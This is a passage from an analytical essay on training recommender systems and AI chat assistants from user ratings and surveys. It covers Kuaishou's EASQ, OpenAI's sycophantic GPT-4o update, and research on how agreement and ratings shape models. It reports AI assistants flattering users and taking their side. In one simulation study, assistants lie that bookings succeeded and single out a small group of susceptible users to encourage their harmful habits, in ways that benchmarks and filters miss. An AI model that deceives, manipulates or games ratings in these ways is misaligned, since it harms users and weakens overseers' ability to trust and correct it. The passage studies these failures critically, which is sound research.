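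Karampatziakis and colleagues presented their work a few months before OpenAI announced its GPT-2 experiments. Their paper cites research on recommending news and videos, but none of the RLHF papers. For the penalty, it cites a 2015 reinforcement learning paper by Schulman and others. Christiano and colleagues had used the algorithm from that same paper to train simulated robots. This shared source explains some of the similarity between the two groups' work without either having copied the other.

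### RLHF comes to recommender systems

Borrowing in the other direction is easy to document because the researchers acknowledge it. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2023) argues that the approach behind ChatGPT also suits recommender systems. The researchers wanted a recommender that would make people watch more per visit and return more often. It is hard to tell which recommendation caused a return visit, so they proposed having a teacher compare two users' histories and choose the one with the better trend. A reward model then learns to score each recommendation so that the histories' total scores predict the teacher's choices.

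The method's citations lead back to the earlier RLHF work. Xue and colleagues cite InstructGPT directly. One of their sources for the Bradley-Terry model is *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023), which has the same lead author and cites the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Xue and colleagues also cite Google's work on survey rewards.

The PrefRec experiment used the histories of about 100,000 users of a short-video platform, but a program supplied the preferences. The program scored each visit from 0 to 5 by comparing its length with the user's average, so a visit three times as long as usual scored 3. It scored the time between visits in a similar way. Given two histories of 100 recommendation requests each, it marked the one with the higher total as preferred. After training on 20,000 of these pairs, PrefRec beat the best of seven other methods by 21% on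 the length of visits and by 55% on their frequency.

Those results come from recorded visits, weighted by how likely the new policy was to have made the same recommendations, and the measure of success was the same 0-to-5 score that the program used to choose. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can help optimize a known score, but it does not test whether the method works with human preferences. PrefRec's teacher also counts an unusually long visit as an improvement, even if the user later regretted it.

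Petrov and Macdonald (2024), in *Aligning GPTRec with Beyond-Accuracy Goals with Reinforcement Learning*, also borrowed from InstructGPT but used no human judgements, because they could already measure their goal. Their recommender first learned to imitate an existing one, much as InstructGPT first imitated its labellers' replies. They then trained it with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used, but replaced the learned reward with a formula that combined accuracy with either variety or a penalty for recommending popular items. In three of four tests, their recommender offered a better trade-off than re-ranking an existing recommender's list.

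### How Kuaishou learns from its survey

Kuaishou's EASQ method, from January 2026, returns to using human answers. It borrows from both fields, and Li and colleagues cite Google's survey papers as well as InstructGPT and DPO. Other researchers had already adapted DPO for recommendation by 2024. Kuaishou wanted its ranking model to learn from new survey answers as they arrived, without the much larger amount of behavioural data outweighing them.

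The engineers added separate parameters for the survey answers, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models. Suppose one layer of the ranking model turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 outputs, which takes a million adjustable weights. LoRA keeps those weights fixed and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. If the inner dimension of these matrices is 8, the correction needs 16,000 weights, few enough to learn from scarce data.

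Let h be the output of the original layer and h_L the output of the LoRA correction. The model then splits into two branches with these inputs:

main ranking branch: h + stop(h_L)

satisfaction branch: stop(h) + h_L

"Stop" means that a branch can use the number, but its errors cannot change the weights that produced it. Both branches therefore receive the same total. The main branch learns from pairs of videos that drew different behaviour, and its errors adjust the original layer. The satisfaction branch, or satisfaction head, learns from pairs with different survey answers, and its errors adjust the LoRA weights. Google blocked errors in a similar way, but its imputation head could use only representations learned from engagement, whereas Kuaishou's LoRA weights add information from the survey answers.

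Each branch contains several small networks called experts, and the model selects which to use for each input. The satisfaction head worked best with fewer experts than the main branch, probably because there were too few survey answers to train many.

Only the main branch ranks videos for users, so what the satisfaction head learns has to reach it during training. Some passes through the LoRA correction, and the rest through a third loss, based on DPO. The total loss is:

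total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × satisfaction loss + λ₂ × DPO loss

The engineers choose λ₁ and λ₂. The separation is incomplete because the DPO loss also adjusts the original layer, so survey answers can change the weights that the behavioural data trains.

### The satisfaction head as a reference

Li and colleagues replaced DPO's frozen reference model with the current satisfaction head, because users' interests change and a frozen model would soon be out of date. For a video that got a better survey answer and one that got a worse answer, let G be the logarithm of the ratio between the main branch's two scores, and let G_s be the same for the satisfaction head. The loss is:

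loss = −log σ(β × (G − G_s))

In ordinary DPO, G_s comes from the policy's own starting point, so the loss depends on how far training has changed the policy's preference between two replies. At Kuaishou, the loss depends on how far the main branch's preference exceeds the satisfaction head's. The head's gap acts as a margin, and the loss keeps falling after the main branch exceeds it, so the loss does not keep the main branch close to the head. It also cannot keep the main branch close to its earlier behaviour, because no earlier version of the branch appears in the formula. If anything keeps the ranking stable, it is the behaviour loss, which continues to train the same branch on far more data.

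The derivative of the loss shows how strongly each pair pushes the main branch to widen its gap:

push = β × σ(β × (G_s − G))

Suppose the satisfaction head scores the two videos at 0.8 and 0.4, a ratio of 2, while the main branch scores them at 0.6 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.2. With Kuaishou's β of 0.1, the push is 0.051. It would be 0.050 if the main branch matched the head's ratio of 2, and 0.045 even if the main branch's ratio were 15. With gaps of this size, the margin hardly matters, and the loss works much like one that simply trains the main branch to rank the better-rated video higher.

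The published tests do not show whether the satisfaction head is useful as a reference. Ranking accuracy fell when Li and colleagues removed the whole DPO loss, but that change also removed the only direct effect of survey pairs on the main branch. Keeping the loss and setting G_s to zero would be a more informative test. Removing LoRA caused a larger drop than removing any other component. Increasing λ₂ improved the results up to a point and then made them worse, which Li and colleagues attribute to the survey objective crowding out what the model learns from behaviour.

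### What the live tests measured

Kuaishou tested EASQ against its existing ranking model for seven days in two parts of its app, using 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
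| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Li and colleagues describe the main gains as statistically significant but publish no margins of error. They also report that Q-rate rose by 1.6% and 1.7%. Q-rate appears to be the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied answers, since the first two rows imply almost exactly these increases. If so, it adds no new evidence. They do not report whether the share of viewers who answered the survey changed, so nonresponse bias could account for part of the improvement.

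They also do not say whether the first two rows compare counts of answers or shares of all answers. Kuaishou attaches surveys to a small fraction of views, so more views should bring more answers of every kind. If the rows compare counts, satisfied answers in the second part of the app grew more slowly than views. The drop in dissatisfied answers is stronger evidence, because people were watching more videos at the time.

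Satisfaction and viewing rose together, but the tests don't show why. People may have watched more because the videos suited them better. The new model may also have predicted behaviour better, since EASQ added network components as well as survey data. To separate these effects, Kuaishou would need to test the same enlarged model without the survey answers. Li and colleagues interpret the extra time in the app as a sign of sustained value to users, but a seven-day test cannot show that the value lasts. Time in the app is also one of the measures the survey was introduced to correct.

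## AI assistants trained on their users' ratings

Researchers at Meta have taken ideas from recommender systems, the reverse of Kuaishou's borrowing from language-model training. In 2025, Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot partly on users' heart reactions. They write that recommender systems' long use of clicks, views and likes inspired their approach, and they cite the 2016 paper on YouTube's recommender. This is direct evidence that platforms influenced the training of an AI assistant, but it comes eight years after Christiano and colleagues' paper and concerns engagement signals, not satisfaction surveys.

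An assistant trained on its own users' ratings resembles a survey-trained recommender more closely than InstructGPT did. People rate replies to their own questions, so no labeller has to guess what a stranger wanted. The developer doesn't pay for the ratings but has little control over who gives them. The main remaining difference from a recommender is that the assistant writes what the user rates.

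### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI uses several rewards in reinforcement learning, each with its own weight. They reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also included newer data and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use information from a user's earlier conversations.

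Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores honest criticism of a business plan 0.3 higher than empty praise, and two changes to the training each raise the score of praise relative to criticism by 0.2. With either change alone, criticism still scores 0.1 higher. With both, praise scores 0.1 higher, but testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

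OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happens broadly. It also reported no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the episode does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

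The A/B test was not an independent check on the new reward, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, along with users' choices between two replies and patterns of use. A model trained on thumbs ratings should get better ratings whether its replies have become more useful or only more flattering.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

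### How strongly people prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had already looked for a preference for agreement in the data used to train reward models. They took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression trained on these labels correctly predicted which reply people had chosen in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

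Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

Training can still turn a modest preference into a strong tendency, as in the example of short and detailed replies. With the same settings, a 56% preference for agreement would lead the best policy to write the agreeable reply 92% of the time. In practice, a reward for truthfulness may reduce this tendency.

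Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

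Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had no internet access and were judging someone else's misconception. A user who holds the false belief might be less likely to prefer the correction.

Optimizing for a reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to adjust its opinion of a text to the user's, and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the picked replies repeated such mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

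Agreeing with the user is often correct, which complicates such studies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta separated cases in which the user was right from those in which the user needed correcting. They had a language model judge the user's claims and grade how agreeable each reply was. Its judgments of whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

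The table shows the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The two replies were often equally agreeable, and these ties count towards neither share.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims (percentage points) | Wrong claims about morals or relationships (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public dataset | Crowd workers asked to imagine they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
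| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Participants recruited in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The positive gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people. Chatbot Arena is the most relevant exception because its voters were real users. When they were wrong about a moral or personal question, they strongly favoured the reply that took their side. The gap there also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for the least consequential claims to 16.3 for the most consequential. But the three datasets contain different questions and replies, so the difference between their results does not come only from who was judging.

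### What agreeable replies do to people

A developer might reasonably provide agreement if people preferred it and it did them no harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how agreement affects people asking for advice about conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

Researchers first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask if they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

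In one of two experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more in the right than the others, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

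Yet participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the other experiment, 804 people read replies to an invented user. The difference in rated quality was also 9%, but the effects on people's judgement of the conflict were larger than in the first experiment.

The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that a single conversation reduced their willingness to make amends. Participants stated their intentions right after the conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who apologized. In the live conversations, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

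The finding about return visits may be a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. If people go back to an assistant that takes their side, a measure based on retention will favour sycophancy just as thumbs ratings do. A longer-term measure would help if people eventually noticed that the flattery had harmed them, but Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants for long enough to find out.

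### Training against simulated users

Rewarding an assistant for harmful replies to real users would be unethical, so Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used language models to play the users. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on ratings that worked like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which can learn from single replies marked good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs of replies. In each round, the newest version of the assistant talked to the simulated users and was then trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

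The researchers built four kinds of conversation. In one, the assistant tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In the other three, it learned to encourage harmful habits, nudge undecided users towards risky choices, and endorse extreme political views. The original model had rarely done most of these things, and the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

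Few real users would reward a therapist-style chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested a mixed population. Most of the simulated users gave high ratings for sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful wishes. The backgrounds of these users suggested that they were dependent on the chatbot or easily persuaded. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

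This kind of targeting is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no better at detecting it, since at that proportion the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in existing safety data improved benchmark scores but had little effect on the therapy-style chatbot, even when that data made up 75% of the training set. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

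These results show that a model can learn to manipulate users when the feedback rewards it, but not how many real users would give such feedback. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they describe one of the four set-ups as unrealistic.

### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

The effects were milder in Meta's experiment with real users. When Han and colleagues gave more weight to predicted Love reactions, users sent more of them, but the chatbot also said goodbye more often. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of replies without the Love reward, 2.0% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% with a weight of 0.3. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after each message.

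People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although a farewell does not make a conversation good. This is a causal failure in the classification Gao and colleagues used. The chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts correlated with people returning, but a chatbot that closes conversations early could discourage use.

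The other main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering out some of the data behind this bias made little difference, so Meta relied on its separate safety reward to counteract it.

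The statistical evidence for an increase in hearts is much stronger at the larger weight. Hearts increased by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 19%) and by 28% at a weight of 0.3 (about 19% to 37%). Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if many prompts came from the same people.

### Why a chat rating may mislead more than a video rating

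A recommender can show a flattering video only if somebody has made one. An assistant can write praise for a particular user's business plan, and if praise earns better ratings, training makes it more likely. Video creators can also influence ratings by flattering their audience and asking for likes, but the recommender cannot alter their videos to attract more likes.

An assistant also talks directly to the person who will rate it, and that person may reveal what he believes, how he feels and how well he takes criticism. Williams and colleagues point out that a model in training usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A model trained on its users' ratings can learn which approach works on which kind of person.

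Researchers at Meta found that information about the user can increase sycophancy even without further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they gave 14 models messages designed to draw out inappropriate agreement. Putting a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different user, whereas a long passage of neutral analysis lowered it slightly. The profiles described invented people, so a real user's history could have a larger or smaller effect. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can add to sycophancy.

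The last difference is in what the rater knows. Someone who watches a comedy video is the best judge of whether she enjoyed it, but someone who asks a chatbot whether his contract is sound doesn't know, so his rating mostly reflects how convincing the answer was. In Meta's data, factual answers tended to get hearts when users perceived them as correct, and users might also perceive a confident error as correct.

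This difference is one of degree. Viewers often can't check a video's claims, such as the claim that the Earth is flat, while a chatbot's user can often check a reply by running the code or cooking the recipe. None of these studies measured chat and video ratings against the same standard of accuracy, so the view that chat ratings mislead more is based on how the two systems work and on separate studies of each.

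### What user ratings get right

User ratings also identify real failures. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said the thumbs data was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's retention data is consistent with this. Han and colleagues found that a new user's odds of still being active in the second week were 7% lower when the share of their first-day replies with a thumbs-down was 10 percentage points higher. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts each person had sent, but the link may not be causal, as with hearts.

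Users can also see things that a hired labeller cannot, such as whether the advice worked. Favourable user feedback helped OpenAI justify launching its April update, and within days of the launch, user feedback was part of the evidence that led the company to withdraw it. By then OpenAI had far more users to learn from and was also looking at other signals, so the ratings alone may not have revealed the problem.

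A model trained on ratings can also help predict how users will respond to a new version of an assistant. Meta used one to score replies from ten successive versions of its chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted chance of a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with its rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using such scores to stop the release of a version that users would like less, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. None of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation might be weaker for versions that had.

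### Predicting satisfaction with AI search summaries

Search engines have begun to combine the two systems more completely. An AI overview is a summary that a language model writes above the usual search results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu tried to predict how satisfied people were with these summaries. They used 6,589 searches by about 5,400 people, who had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up survey.

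Behaviour is harder to interpret here than in ordinary search. If someone spends more than 30 seconds on a page listed below the overview, the page was probably useful, but it's unclear whether the overview was. The overview may have failed to answer the question, or it may have answered it so well that the person wanted to read more.

The researchers therefore had a language model consider each action in context, including the text of any page the user opened. The model decides whether each action suggests satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, and then predicts the rating. They trained it by reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on how close the prediction was to the user's answer:

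reward for accuracy = 1 − |predicted rating − actual rating| / 4

A prediction of 4 earned a reward of 0.75 if the user gave a 5, and 0.25 if the user gave a 1. The model also earned a reward for interpreting the most important actions the same way as a larger model. Without this second reward, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings fell from 0.46 to 0.41.

The table compares several ways of predicting the ratings for 1,318 searches that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

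| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| An automatic measure of whether the overview is faithful to its sources | 0.04 |
| An automatic measure of whether the overview is relevant to the question | 0.32 |
| The best language-model judge that saw only the search and the overview | 0.37 |
| A standard statistical model using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 |
| The researchers' method | 0.46 |

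Even the best predictions were off by an average of about 1.1 points on a five-point scale. They are also predictions for people who chose to answer, so nonresponse bias may affect them.

Wang and colleagues suggest, as a possible next step, using predicted satisfaction directly as a reward for training the system that writes the overviews. A search company would then survey its users, predict the missing answers, and train a language model to write text with high predicted satisfaction.

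Such a reward would have to score practice overviews that nobody has read, so it would have no user behaviour to interpret. In a test with an untrained version of the method, removing the behavioural data reduced the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35. The near-zero correlation for faithfulness is a more serious concern. It may be partly because the automatic measure is poor, since other measures of accuracy did somewhat better. But if users seldom notice when a summary misreports its sources, training on their satisfaction would do little to prevent such errors.

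Meta's researchers were more cautious. In a paper on sycophancy dated October 2026, they recommend using more representative groups of raters and checking preference data for cases in which people reward agreement with a false claim. Developers could then give those cases less weight before training. The researchers also warn that a model trained on data in which users are mostly right may learn that agreement earns a reward, and keep agreeing when a user is wrong. Both papers make recommendations for research and development and do not describe how Meta or Baidu trains its current products.

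## Which platform practices would help with assistants

Platforms have used surveys in ranking for about a decade. Much of what outsiders know about the results comes from the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarized in 2024. Its 18 participants spent a day looking for consensus on each of 20 propositions. Five of the seven platforms present said they already used surveys about individual items.

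Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such surveys can produce higher retention than engagement ranking. The table shows the support for this claim and four others.

| Claim | Workshop testimony | Public figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted survey answers helps retention | Several platforms had a predictor that correlated with long-term retention | No clear ones known in 2024 |
| It can also improve the quality of what people see | Several platforms found questions whose answers tracked their quality measures | Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test that used predicted "worth your time" answers for political posts |
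| Ranking by quality measures often raises long-term retention | Participants generally agreed | Facebook users without some of these measures saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but were less active after two years |
| Ranking changes seldom move satisfaction with the product | Participants agreed, with occasional exceptions | One major Facebook change raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5% |
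| Ranking changes seldom move well-being or polarization | One platform said changes were sometimes possible | Effects were typically below 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks |

The retention claim matters most to a company but has the weakest public support. A correlation between a predictor and retention does not show that ranking by the predictor caused anyone to return. Many of the publicly available numbers come from leaked Facebook documents, so they may not be typical of other platforms.

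Small effects on well-being are also hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000.

Narrow survey questions work better than broad ones. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. An assistant's developer would likewise learn more by asking users whether a reply glossed over a problem than by asking how satisfied they are overall. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI chat assistant users, found almost identical satisfaction ratings for the top three assistants. People tend to keep using an assistant that suits them, so similar ratings do not mean the assistants are equally good.

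### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement ranking with people's stated preferences. They recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

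The engagement-based tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political groups (by 0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Participants slightly preferred the engagement-based tweets overall (by 0.06), but among political tweets they preferred the recent ones (by 0.18). Engagement ranking therefore went against stated preferences mainly on politics.

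The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They sorted each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

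When people are asked what they want, they may therefore choose to hear less from those who disagree with them, much as some chatbot users reward sycophancy. Milli and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding a second objective, breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Hostility fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side than they did in the other feeds.

Nobody used the simulated feed, and half of its candidate tweets had already been selected for engagement. The feed also relied on people's actual answers. A platform would have to predict most of those answers, and the effects would probably be smaller because the correlation between predictions and answers is typically 0.2.

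### Asking a random sample

Few people volunteer ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, for nine weeks. They pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. An assistant trained only on such ratings learns from unusual moments and from people who like giving ratings.

A developer can instead choose at random whom to ask. It should sample people as well as replies, because otherwise someone who sends 100 messages a day will get 20 times as many questions as someone who sends five. Random sampling would not solve nonresponse. Users answered only about 2% of surveys on the platforms described earlier, and propensity weighting corrects only for differences that the developer can see.

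Anthropic already uses a prompted survey in Claude Code, its coding assistant. Its *Data usage* page describes a question, "How is Claude doing this session?", and users can set the probability that it appears. The survey records the user's rating or dismissal, but not the conversation. This protects privacy but makes a bad rating hard to explain. A separate question asks for permission to upload the transcript, and people who agree may differ from those who only give a rating.

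*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta samples users' conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and asks trained annotators to judge the replies. No character, however popular, can supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% of the sample must be opening turns. Using annotators avoids the problem of users not answering surveys, but annotators cannot report whether a conversation helped the user.

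Showing users a survey question at random is easy and is clearly better than thumbs ratings for measuring an assistant. It is less useful for training, because answers would be scarce and most people would still ignore the question.

### Asking again later

Some platforms ask about a session when the user starts the next one. Meta has also asked Facebook and Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days, including any bullying or misinformation. Asking later gives people time to reflect but makes their answers harder to connect to a particular post.

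Delaying the survey should help more in chat than in recommender systems, because advice often has a result that the user can check. Someone who asks whether a lease is sound may know more after a dispute with the landlord. The assistant could then ask a specific question, such as whether a clause it called harmless has caused any trouble.

*RLHS* (2025) showed evaluators a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they rated it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings made the advice more useful than training on immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, but weaker evidence for a follow-up survey, because real outcomes can take months and depend on much besides the advice.

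A follow-up survey inside the assistant also misses people who have stopped using it. Suppose 1,000 people act on an assistant's advice, and it works for 700 of them. If 80% of those people return, but only 40% of the others do, the assistant can survey 560 people with good results and 120 with bad ones. Even if all 680 answer, the advice will seem to have worked 82% of the time instead of 70%. The developer could reduce this bias by contacting people outside the product, such as by email, if they have agreed to it.

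Delayed questions would still miss some harms that users don't notice. A man whose chatbot assured him that he was right in a quarrel may still think so a month later, because he never heard the other side. Delayed questions are most useful for advice with a clear result, and they require the developer to store some record of the conversation.

### Keeping an outcome measure out of training

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and to help judge it, so the ratings could not provide an independent check. A developer can avoid this by using at least one measure only for evaluation.

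Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions in a platform's ranking formula from the measures used to decide on launches, to set team goals and to set company goals. Large platforms partly separate these roles, but the same kind of signal often serves several of them. For example, a platform may rank items by predicted clicks and then count clicks to decide whether to launch a change.

Anthropic's survey is a clearer example of keeping survey answers separate from training. The company states that the answers, including any transcripts users share afterwards, cannot be used to train its models. The policy shows that this separation is possible, but the company does not report what it does with the results, so we cannot tell from the policy whether it has prevented any problem.

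Nie and colleagues evaluated their model on conversations they had not used for training, which guards against mistaking adaptation to the training conversations for general improvement. However, some of the evaluation relied on the same reward model that had guided the training, so any general bias in that reward model would affect both training and evaluation.

An outcome measure can influence a model without appearing in the training data if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer tests eight equally good versions with a survey whose random error has a standard deviation of half a point. The version with the highest score will appear about 0.7 points better than average by luck alone, so the developer should survey people again about the chosen version. A developer who keeps choosing versions by the same question will also select for whatever makes people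 answer that question favourably.

Keeping satisfaction measures out of training is hard in chat because people express satisfaction in the conversation itself. One Cider Chat user wrote, "Thanks, that fixed the build error". A model trained on such conversations could learn to elicit thanks even if the developer excluded every formal rating. Holding a measure out of training is still worthwhile, but it works best when it tracks something the conversation does not reveal, such as whether the code still worked a week later.

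### Holding some users back for months

In a holdout experiment, a company withholds a change from a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. Platforms commonly run these experiments for 6 to 12 months to see whether a team has met its goals, but some last much longer. Twitter kept a group on a largely chronological feed starting in 2016, and a 2022 study found that these users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

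Long tests matter because early results can be misleading, as they were when Facebook removed quality measures from its ranking for some users. Early results for flattery could be similarly misleading if people enjoy it for a week and then stop trusting the assistant. But people could also grow more dependent on an assistant that agrees with them, and a short test cannot distinguish these cases.

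Nie and colleagues tested each new version of Meta's characters for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Each test compared a new version with the current one, so the results don't show the combined effect of the new versions over a year. Total engagement also grew, but Nie and colleagues caution that the new models were not the only reason.

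Holdouts are harder to run for an assistant. Meta released those eight versions in about nine months, and a group left on the oldest one would have missed improvements and safety fixes along with any harmful changes. A better comparison group would get every update, but with each version trained without user ratings. The developer would have to train and run a second model, which is expensive but feasible, since Meta did so in its experiment with heart reactions.

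Holdouts suit assistants better than platforms in one respect. An assistant writes its own replies, so there are no creators whose responses the experiment would miss. It would still miss effects on people other than the user, such as the partner of someone who asks for advice about a quarrel.

The group also has to be large. If 2% of people answered a well-being survey, each group would need nearly 8 million people to detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations. Of the five practices, this one has the strongest support from platforms' own experience, but only companies with very large audiences could use it to detect small changes in well-being.

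### Capping the weight of user ratings

Some platforms cap or rescale the signals from reports and blocks, because people use these controls strategically against content they oppose. These platforms may also give less weight to users whose reports have been unreliable. A chatbot developer could similarly limit how many ratings it takes from one person.

Such a limit stops a few people from dominating the data, but it would not prevent the targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues found in their simulations. That targeting did not depend on any of those users giving unusually many ratings.

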